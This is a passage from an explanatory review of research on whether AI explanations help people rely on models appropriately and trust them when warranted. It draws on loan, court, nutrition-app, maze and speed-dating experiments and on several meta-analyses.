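2. Readers can tell good reasons from bad ones.
3. Readers make the effort to do so.
4. Readers adjust case by case, following the model when its reasons are good and overriding it when they are bad.

The first premise is about faithfulness, so researchers can test it without human participants, for example by deleting the features listed in an explanation or by randomising the model's weights. Some saliency maps have failed such tests.

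To test the second, researchers could take explanations they know to be sound or flawed and pay people for sorting them correctly. They should include right predictions with bad explanations and wrong predictions with good ones. Otherwise, participants could do well just by knowing the right answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports that Morrison and colleagues have already extended Schemmer's ratios to such combinations.

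People may find it hardest to rely on AI advice appropriately when they most need it. Relative AI reliance concerns people whose first judgement was wrong, and they often lack the knowledge to solve the task. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a child who has seen only big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. An AI system says it is a dog and highlights part of the picture. The child has to learn from the explanation what small dogs look like while also judging whether the explanation makes sense.

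The second premise also holds only if good reasons tend to accompany right answers. A low income and a short time in the job were sensible reasons to doubt that the loan applicant would repay, but she might have repaid. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which was a bad reason, but it was usually right. Before recruiting participants, researchers should check whether the quality of a model's reasons predicts its errors. If it doesn't, even someone who judged the reasons perfectly could not use them to catch mistakes.

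To test the third premise, researchers can record whether people open the explanation, ask them afterwards what it contained, and vary how much they gain by checking. Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit, and rely less blindly on AI for an email to their boss than for judging the tone of a tweet. However, in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake tended to follow wrong advice more often. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI system's conclusion can lead people to examine its reasoning less closely.

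The time people take is a poor measure of useful effort. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice. They had become more reluctant to follow the model without becoming clearly better at judging it.

Testing the fourth premise requires comparing the effect of explanations on right and wrong advice. For the 100 loans, counting only disagreements, explanations raise the share of right advice that officers follow from 50% to 70%, and the share of wrong advice from 30% to 60%. The increase is larger for wrong advice, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people follow advice more often, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. It warns against taking the resulting improvement as evidence that people had become better at telling right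 advice from wrong. People may follow advice more often because they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

Even if all four premises hold, the argument establishes appropriate reliance, not trust. To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust before and after making the model better or worse. Researchers could run this test with and without explanations. If explanations work as intended, trust should follow the model's quality more closely among people who see them.

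The third premise may also conflict with the goal. Loi and a co-author (2022) draw on the philosophical account of "trust as anti-monitoring", which holds that trusting someone partly means no longer checking on them. On this account, an explanation that makes the officer trust the model also gives him less reason to read the next explanation. He may need to never fully trust the model in order to catch its occasional mistakes.

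### How studies measure appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found three views of the concept. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores what the person thought beforehand. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which uses the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view, which measures whether the system's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

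The choice of view can change the result considerably, as the same 100 loans show:

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, traditional view | 16 of 30 (53%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Over-reliance, appropriateness view | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Under-reliance, traditional view | 15 of 70 (21%) | 9 of 70 (13%) |
| Under-reliance, appropriateness view | 15 of 30 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

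The traditional view counts the ten loans that both the officer and the model got wrong as over-reliance, although the officer would have made those mistakes anyway. It also makes under-reliance look rarer by including the 40 loans that both got right. In terms of dominance, the model's influence was beneficial in 15 cases and harmful in 6 without explanations, and beneficial in 21 and harmful in 12 with them, a difference of nine both times. Researchers who compare over-reliance rates between studies therefore need to know which view each study took.

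The review counts seven studies in which interventions helped, five in which they did harm and six in which they had no explicit effect. These categories can overlap, and the counts do not add up to 22. They do not measure how often explanations work. The helpful interventions include second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think about the advice. The harmful influences include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system, neither of which is meant as an aid. The review lists explanations based on features or examples mostly under "no effect".

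Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and seven used simulated advice instead of a real AI system. The use of novices matters most for the second premise, because novices often cannot judge whether a model's reasons are good. An experienced loan officer might benefit from an explanation that doesn't help a novice, but might also be more confident in his own judgement and ignore the explanation.

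### Whether participants could have done better

Calling someone's decision over-reliance implies that they should have decided differently. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments do not give participants enough information to work out what they should do. If a forecast gives a high chance of rain, taking an umbrella is a good decision even if the day stays dry. Researchers should therefore compare people's choices with the best choice they could have made with the information they had, not just with what happened.

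To make that choice, participants need to know how likely the possible outcomes are, how informative the advice is and how the researchers will score them. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed:

| Decision | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Do not book | −0.5 | +0.8 |

If p is the probability of a delay, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5p and not booking has one of −0.5 + 1.3p. Booking is better only if p is below about 36%. Suppose a model predicts with 60% confidence that a flight will be on time, and such predictions are right 60% of the time. The chance of a delay is then 40%, so a participant should not book, despite the favourable prediction. If the flight leaves on time, a researcher who checks only whether people followed correct advice will record this as under-reliance.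 A participant who did not know the scores could not have worked out the best choice.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and seven of those did so in every condition. In four others, it was impossible to tell whether participants had enough information. Only seven of the 39 judged participants by the same scoring rule that determined their pay.

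Some researchers told participants how accurate the model was in general, but then showed them cases where its accuracy was different. The 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues has a related problem. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with the help of a model that was right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them, and told participants neither figure. Half the reviews were genuine, so advice that was right half the time contained no information by itself. A participant who knew this might reasonably have ignored the advice unless the explanation helped, while one who assumed that the model was good might reasonably have followed it.

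Some results of such experiments remain valid despite the objection. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not, and both groups otherwise have the same information, a difference in how often they follow the model is still an effect of the explanations. But the researchers cannot conclude that people in either group were biased.

Experiments that give participants enough information can also show where a decision went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. A loan officer might start with a wrong idea of how many borrowers default, misread the explanation, give it too much or too little weight, or estimate the risk sensibly but still make the wrong decision. A clearer chart would help only with misreading.

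They also recommend comparing people with the best result they could have achieved. The officers could have decided all 100 loans correctly if they could recognise all 30 of the model's mistakes, including the ten they also made themselves. But if the files and explanations reveal only some of those mistakes, the best achievable result is lower, and not all of the gap between 69 and 100 is the officers' fault.

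## Whether explanations raise the trust people report

People tend to report slightly more trust in AI systems that are more explainable. Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Sixty of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation.

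A correlation of 0.196 means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. If every study had compared two equally large groups, one with explanations and one without, average trust would be about 0.4 standard deviations higher in the group with explanations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the explanation would report more trust about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The correlation is weak on the scale that Atf and Lewis use, where moderate correlations start at 0.3, although they call it moderate in the abstract.

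### Limits of the meta-analysis

About 78% of the variation in the studies' results comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations between explainability and trust at 0.009, which implies that most of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.37. Explainability and trust may therefore be almost unrelated in one setting and clearly related in another, so the average correlation is a poor guide for any particular lender.

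Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. If researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results, one lower corner of the plot is usually empty. Atf and Lewis judged their plot symmetrical and concluded that there was little bias, but they report no statistical test, and symmetry is hard to judge by eye when the true correlations vary this much.

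The studies came from a search of three databases for computer science papers with the words "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. This would have missed papers that used only "interpretability" or "transparency". The search produced 1,305 results, and the 90 studies that remained cover very different subjects, including data governance, bias mitigation and interface design. "Explainability" may not mean the same thing in all of them, and an average across them may not describe any one thing.

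A correlation also does not show that explanations caused the trust. Atf and Lewis excluded studies that did not report certain statistics, such as composite reliability, which measures how well a questionnaire's items fit together. This suggests that many of the correlations compare two sets of answers from the same people. A loan officer who likes the lender's software may rate it as both clear and trustworthy, even though neither opinion caused the other. Atf and Lewis's conclusion that explainability "does indeed bolster trust" goes further than their data allow.

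Röber and colleagues note that questionnaires can suffer from unreliable answers, biases and misunderstood items. They also note that some studies of counterfactual explanations found an effect on trust and others did not.

### An imagined court ruling

Experiments can show whether explanations cause trust, because the researchers decide who receives one. In a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

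| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

Cognitive trust rose by 1.4 points, a large effect for a few lines of text. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation in the meta-analysis would correspond to a rise of only about 0.6 points. This comparison is rough because the press release does not give the actual standard deviation.

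However, the headline that people trust such rulings if somebody explains the AI is too strong. With an explanation, participants were on average close to neutral (4 on a seven-point scale) about the reliability of the process, and their emotional confidence was still negative. They also remained more inclined to appeal than not.

The researchers attribute most of the effect to procedural justice, the feeling that a process is fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of this, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the explanations and not the feeling of respect. Participants who trusted the process more for some other reason may also have reported feeling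 respected.

Nobody in the study had lost a real case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how organisations evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how people in the UK were affected when an AI-assisted process triaged, advised on or decided their own cases. Someone who has lost custody of a child or a large sum of money may read an explanation much more critically than a survey participant, or may appeal regardless of what it says.

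### Explanations with no content

If an explanation raises trust mainly by signalling respect, its content may matter little. A much earlier experiment by Langer and colleagues found something similar between people. A researcher asked 120 people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", a reason that applies to anyone using a copier.

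In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether this also works for software. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight. Ten received no explanations. Ten received real ones, which described what the app calculated from the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. The other ten received placebic explanations, which had the form of a reason but no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

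On a five-point scale, the median answer to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other questions about trust, the median was the same for placebic and real explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group given explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

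The answers about understanding are more worrying. Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those given real explanations and two of those given none. The eight had learned nothing about the algorithm beyond what they could have inferred from the task. People can therefore feel they understand a system when they do not, so a rise in reported understanding or trust is not evidence that an explanation has informed anyone.

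The experiment was very small, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the results for significance. If explanations made no difference, a split of four salads to none between two groups of ten would occur about 9% of the time. All the participants had a background in IT. One of the placebic explanations also had some content, because it assured people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to this assurance rather than to the form of the sentence.

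Poor explanations can also backfire. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. Participants whose explanations did not make sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who received bogus explanations of the AI's predictions followed those predictions less often than people who received no explanations.

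These results may differ because people could check some explanations but not others. Anyone can see that a classifier has highlighted the wrong part of a photograph, and most people have some opinion about a song. Users of the nutrition app could not check a statement about what the algorithm needed, and a loan applicant who receives a vague letter is in much the same position. Researchers have also found that misleading explanations can raise trust, and *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes them as a particular concern when users can hardly judge whether the system is correct.

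Eiband and colleagues recommend that experiments include a group that receives placebic explanations, which convey no useful information. The court study compared its explanations only with no explanation, so its results cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. The process and outcome explanations differed in content but reduced the intention to appeal by similar amounts, which would make sense if receiving an explanation mattered more than the information in it.

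### Showing people whether the model was right

People can also decide how much to trust a model by looking at its results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw the estimate of a model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. More accurate estimates earned them more money.

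Some participants saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, others saw a chart for the particular couple, and others saw neither. In each of these groups, half the participants also received outcome feedback, meaning that they learned after each final estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date. Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model:

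weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Someone who first estimates 30%, sees the model's estimate of 70% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ahn and colleagues call this behavioural trust, but it measures reliance.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the charts raised it by an estimated 0.09 to 0.15 or so. Only one of the four estimates for the charts was statistically significant, and that result depended on how the researchers treated people whose first estimate was already close to the model's. The experiments are therefore consistent with a small effect of explanations, but the effect of feedback was larger and more reliable. The charts were apparently not too difficult, since no participant reported trouble understanding the system.

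The trust that feedback produced was closer to warranted trust, because it also responded to the model's mistakes. When following the model made their estimate worse, participants with feedback gave its advice less weight for the next couple. Participants without feedback did not do this, because they could not know that the advice had made their estimates worse.

But people also overreacted. With feedback, they went past the model's estimate in 21.3% of cases, up from 8.5%, for example by moving from 30% to 90% when the model's estimate was 70%. They moved away from the model's estimate in 6.6% of cases, up from 3.2%. Extreme reactions of either kind tended to make their estimates worse. Feedback improved accuracy significantly in only one of the two experiments, and the charts did not improve it in either.

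A lender would find it difficult to give loan officers this kind of feedback in daily work. An officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could instead have officers practise on old loans with known outcomes, although this would leave out the applicants it refused.

Trust can also depend on who made a system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna by Cech and Wagner, in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed explanations of how it calculated the figures, but the explanations made little difference to how they used the tool. They trusted it largely because it was developed by researchers rather than a for-profit company.

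### Whether fewer appeals are a good result

A court might welcome the finding that explanations make people less inclined to appeal, since appeals take time and money. But whether this is good for the people concerned depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose the lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them by mistake, and half of each group appeals when the letter gives no explanation. Two other letters could each reduce the number of appeals to 30:

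| Letter | Appeals from 80 correctly refused | Appeals from 20 wrongly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Explanation that lists the data used | 14 | 16 | 30 |

The reassuring letter discourages everyone equally, so four people who would have had a mistake corrected no longer appeal. The letter that lists the data lets people check the data for errors, so more of those with a good case appeal and fewer of the rest do. In a study that recorded only the total number of appeals, or the average intention to appeal, the two letters would look equally successful.

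So the Dublin result is good news only if the rulings are sound, and AI-assisted rulings may not always be. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on a study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, which found that persuasive arguments could sway the verdicts of AI models acting as judges, sometimes to a striking degree. Someone who lost because the other side had a more persuasive lawyer may have good grounds for appeal, and an explanation that mainly makes her feel better about the process could keep her from bringing an appeal she might win.

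### The value of feeling respected

One reply is that an explanation can be good for people even if it does not help them find mistakes. Losing a case is easier to bear if the court has treated the loser with respect, and many people think courts owe everyone this treatment whatever the outcome. According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, letting people contest decisions both helps correct errors and respects their dignity, either as rational, autonomous agents or as people in social relationships with others.

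This is a good reason to explain even decisions that nobody will overturn, and it partly answers the earlier puzzle about why an applicant who cannot appeal or reapply might still be entitled to reasons. But it is a reason to respect people, not just to make them feel respected. A court that sent every losing party the same empty paragraph might score higher for respect on a questionnaire without having shown any. If respect means treating people as rational agents, the court has to give them its actual reasons in a form they can assess and reject.

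People's sense of fairness also depends on whether they think a decision is right. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. Giving litigants a hearing and making the AI's decisions more interpretable both narrowed this gap. The gap came more from beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case than from doubts about whether the parties could express their views. Respect may still be the reason explanations raised trust in the Dublin study, which did not compare AI judges with human ones. But if a court wants people to consider its AI-assisted rulings fair, it probably also has to show that the rulings are accurate.

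### Enforcing trust or helping people judge

Atf and Lewis distinguish trust enforcement from trust empowerment. An organisation enforces trust when it presents selected information to make people trust its system, and empowers people when it gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide how much to trust the system. They counted both as trust in their meta-analysis, so the correlation of 0.196 combines results that may come from persuasion with results that may come from better judgement.

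On the second view, an explanation can succeed by lowering trust. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin, the critic of explaining opaque models, and her colleagues, who say that readable models may well create distrust because they only let users decide whether to trust them. If a loan officer sees that a model gives too much weight to short job tenure and stops trusting it for people who recently changed jobs, the explanation has worked, even though a trust questionnaire would count it as a failure.

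The distinction is less clear in practice, because a lender may leave something out simply to keep its letter readable.

Researchers could still test whether an explanation helps people judge a decision or only persuades them. They could adapt the earlier test for warranted trust by varying the decision instead of the model. Some participants would receive a refusal based on correct data and others a refusal based on an obvious error, with both explained in the same way. If trust rises equally in both groups, the explanation is only persuading people. If trust rises when the data are correct and falls when there is an error, the explanation is helping them judge.

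## Whether explanations improve reliance and decisions

If an explanation helps people judge a model, they should follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people tasks with known answers and help from a model that makes some mistakes. In several influential experiments, explanations did not help people catch the mistakes, and some explanations made the mistakes harder to catch. So researchers have since studied why people overlook useful information in explanations, and when they notice it.

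### A readable model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model, a linear formula like the lender's. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same either way. Any difference between these groups therefore came from whether they saw the formula.

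In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of ten ordinary New York apartments and then of two with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood how it worked. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Most would have done better by accepting the predictions. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who did not. For the other unusual apartment, which was real, participants who had no model made the best estimates.

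A second experiment with 750 people used prices typical of the whole United States and had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned there was a model. This time, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the difference. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the formula guessed well, so they had an inflated price in mind when they made their estimate. The formula's numbers may also have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still corrected the model less. This difference disappeared when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms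 and bathrooms.

These results favour distraction, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call information overload. But the message is an imperfect test because it also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account, which is close to telling people what to do.

The formula was a complete and perfectly faithful explanation, so a misleading explanation method cannot have caused these failures. A loan officer who sees every term of the lender's formula might likewise check the arithmetic but miss that the debt figure is out of date.

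### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined eight earlier studies in which people made better decisions with explanations, and found that the AI alone would have done even better in all of them. In the New York apartment study, for example, people's estimates were wrong by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model's own error was $200,000. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to follow a better model more often.

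To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed the task in each group. For the reviews, they paid an extra bonus to anyone who got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by always following the AI.

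One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported its second choice. An adaptive version included support for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. People who also saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers had written the explanations by hand.

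On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but the effect was too small to improve their overall accuracy.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy to see. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have noticed the mistakes and relied on the AI less.

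Röber and colleagues more recently found another increase in reliance that is hard to interpret. In the last part of their house-price experiment, participants chose for each house whether to give their own estimate or let the AI decide. People who had seen counterfactuals with ranges of values let the AI decide significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. Single counterfactuals and lists of important features had no significant effect. People tended to make larger errors when they made their own estimates, so letting the AI decide was usually sensible. But the result does not show that ranges helped them choose which houses to leave to the AI.

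The effect also disappeared when the researchers hid three of each house's ten features. Most people in every group then left the decision to the AI, with or without explanations. The paper's abstract calls ranges superior to the other kinds of explanation, but only the comparison with no explanation was statistically significant.

Written reasons can have the same one-sided effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Knows Best?* that GPT-4's reasons led people to follow wrong advice more often without making them more accurate overall.

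### Making people think before they see the advice

One account of over-reliance is that people do not engage with explanations. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking, which takes more effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. If so, better explanations will not help much unless something makes people think about them.

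Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose, and Buçinca and colleagues tested three similar measures, which they call cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and was right three quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, so a careful participant could have noticed that this ingredient was not on its list.

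Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to click a button to see them, choose an answer first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image.

| Result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
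| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of right choices on meals where the AI was wrong. But people without any AI still did much better on those meals, so the AI's mistakes made decisions considerably worse even with forcing.

Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. The AI's suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the scored meals, so the averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. This rough estimate suggests that people who had to think first also rejected more good advice.

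It is unclear whether the explanations contributed to the improvement. Everyone in the forcing groups saw an explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues report no group that had to wait or answer first and then saw only a suggestion. People may have caught more mistakes because they studied the explanation, or just because they had time to look at the photograph. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so comparing them does not settle the question.

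People also did not like the systems with forcing, which helped them but which they found more complex. Across the experiment, those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A lender that chose its software based on loan officers' preferences could easily end up with the version that lets the most mistakes through.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy demanding mental work, the share of fully correct replacements when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove, so it is less clear that forcing helps one group more.

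### Whether people read explanations at all

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of low engagement, partly by accident. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which facts about the student mattered, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

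To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people they tested this way, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases across the experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

These participants solved the tasks about as well as people the researchers had tested in person, so they were not simply careless. The hidden instruction was in the explanation of an easy case, where the AI agreed with the choice that every tested participant had already made, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

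When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Relative AI reliance was therefore 0.48 and relative self-reliance 0.66. So people distinguished good advice from bad, but not very well. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by always following the AI, which was right about 11 of the 15 students.

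Spending more time on an explanation did not necessarily lead to a better decision. People spent the most time on texts and bar charts, which were also the most likely to change their minds. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this comparison or test it statistically, but it is a reason not to treat engagement as the goal.

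### Making mistakes cheap to find

People who skip an explanation because they already agree with the AI may be making a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of a right answer. On this account, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

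They describe the trade-off in words, but a simple version of it fits in one line. Checking is worthwhile if

c < p × q × L

Here c is the effort of checking, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that the check reveals a mistake, and L is the loss a mistake would cause the person deciding. Suppose a wrong decision leads to an hour of extra work for a loan officer, the model is wrong a fifth of the time, and reading the explanation reveals half of the model's mistakes. Reading it then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes of extra work on average. The officer should therefore read the explanation if that takes three minutes, but follow the model without checking if it takes ten. If the explanation never reveals a mistake, q is zero and reading it wastes time.

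Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The first study had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Highlighting the path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit on the small and medium mazes. On the large mazes, it reduced over-reliance and also seemed to improve accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect on medium mazes too, so the result only partly confirmed their prediction. The overall pattern still makes sense, because people can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a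 path through it, while a highlighted path through a large maze saves them a lot of searching.

Later studies varied how easy the explanation was to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" are laborious to follow, while a highlighted path that turns blue after crossing a wall makes the mistake obvious. Easier explanations reduced over-reliance more. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it, and people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or accompanied hard tasks. The payment result conflicts with *Raising the Stakes*, which found that people with more to lose tended to follow wrong advice more often. Higher stakes may improve checking only when people have a practical way to check.

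Low engagement and the effort of checking overlap as explanations of over-reliance, since both assume that people avoid mental effort. They differ on whether people must be made to think. Nobody forced the participants with large mazes to study the path, and they still caught more mistakes than those who saw only the suggested exit, which is good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that cognitive forcing can itself be understood as changing what people give up by thinking, since a person who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses less by using that time to think.

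Unlike most explanations, however, a path through a maze lets people check the answer itself. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify that the AI's output is correct. The researchers in the maze studies simulated the AI and generated the paths themselves, so the paths did not show how a real model reached its answers.

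Many explanations do not let people fully verify a model's decision. Attributions for the loan refusal let the officer check only part of it, such as whether the applicant's debt is really 12,000. An explanation that displays this figure and its date would make that check very easy, although it would reveal nothing about the model's weights.

### What the experiments show together

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so pooled results are useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

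They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If results in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about two thirds of the time. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), so on average it would have been better to leave the decision entirely to one of them.

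Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that went with better or worse results. Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference, and neither did whether they saw the AI's confidence. What mattered was whether people were better than the AI to begin with:

- When people alone were more accurate, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46.
- When the AI alone was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54.

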